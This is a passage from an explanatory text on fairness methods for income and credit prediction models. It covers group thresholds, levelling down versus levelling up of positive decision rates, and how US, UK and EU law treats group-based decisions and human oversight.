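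Goethals and colleagues give a theoretical reason to keep the original order. They imagine a fair world in which each person has an unbiased probability of a high income, and a model trained on biased data that gives different scores. If the bias preserves the ranking within each group, applying one threshold per group to the biased scores reproduces the optimal decisions of the fair world. In their example, women's scores are 10 per cent too low at every level of education. A threshold of 0.50 for men and 0.45 for women corrects this bias exactly, and reordering people of the same sex would only do harm.

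The argument fails if the bias affects some members of a group more than others. Suppose employers underpay mothers but pay other women fairly. Lowering the threshold for all women would give some childless women a "high" prediction even though their scores needed no correction, and would still miss some mothers whose scores are far too low. A method that reorders women could do better if it moved mothers up. Goethals and colleagues point out that the methods they tested reorder people without assuming such bias within groups, so there is no particular reason to expect these methods to move the right people.

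Krco and colleagues accept that disagreement between methods is not necessarily a problem. They recommend that developers check how many people a method affects, who those people are, in which direction their predictions change, how the overall positive decision rate changes and which subgroups still have a large gap. They also suggest letting users or society set a second criterion for whose predictions should change. For example, a lender might flip only predictions with p above 0.4, or never withdraw an existing customer's approval.

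### Levelling down and levelling up

The reject option result in the table is a case of levelling down. Men's positive decision rate fell by 18.6 percentage points and women's stayed at 8.8 per cent, so no woman gained anything. Unlike IFAC's rejections, these men's cases don't go to a reviewer, so the lower rate is final.

Demographic parity does not require this. The table below compares three ways of completely closing the 11.25-point gap in the invented population, which is two thirds men and one third women and has evenly spread scores.

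| Whose predictions change | Flips per 1,000 people | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Men only, from "high" to "low" | 75 | 1.69 points |
| Women only, from "low" to "high" | 37.5 | 0.84 points |
| Both, at the optimal thresholds | 50 | 0.56 points |

Levelling up loses half as much accuracy as levelling down in this population, because women are the smaller group, so fewer predictions have to change. A developer who levels up so that no man loses a "high" prediction would lose only 0.28 points more accuracy than at the optimal thresholds. This extra loss would be larger if few women had scores near one half.

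Levelling up can also harm some of the people it is meant to help. About 61 per cent of the women who gain a "high" prediction in this example actually have a low income. If that prediction got them a loan, many of them might be unable to repay it.

If the number of positive decisions is fixed, as when an employer can offer only 50 interviews, each extra interview for a woman means one fewer for a man. A fall in men's rate is then not levelling down in Mittelstadt and colleagues' sense, because someone else benefits. Goethals and colleagues argue that studies should account for such limits when comparing methods, since a method that changes the total number of positive predictions may be unusable in practice.

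### Group membership and human oversight in law

Group thresholds can give a man and a woman with the same estimated probability different answers purely because of their sex, which is disparate treatment under US law. Title VII bans separate cut-off scores in employment tests, so an employer could not safely defend group thresholds by pointing to the smaller gap. IFAC also uses sex and race when it decides whose predictions to reject. It is less clear how a court would view that, because a person still decides the rejected cases.

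UK law draws a similar line between direct and indirect discrimination. Sargeant and colleagues explain that direct discrimination, meaning worse treatment because of a protected characteristic, can almost never be justified. They think rejecting uncertain predictions is unlikely to count as direct discrimination, because uncertainty is too loosely connected with any one group. It could be indirect discrimination, which a lender can justify as a proportionate means to a legitimate aim. The lender would have to show why a less discriminatory alternative would not work. Sargeant and colleagues list a different uncertainty threshold for each group as one such alternative, but a rule that depends on a person's group seems closer to direct discrimination than the neutral rule it would replace.

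Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many used for credit scoring and recruitment. The people responsible must be able to disregard or override a system's output and must be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. Lenders and colleagues present IFAC as a way to implement this oversight, and note that the law gives little detail on how to carry it out. The article sets no minimum accuracy for reviewers, so a company could use reviewers whose accuracy is well below break-even.
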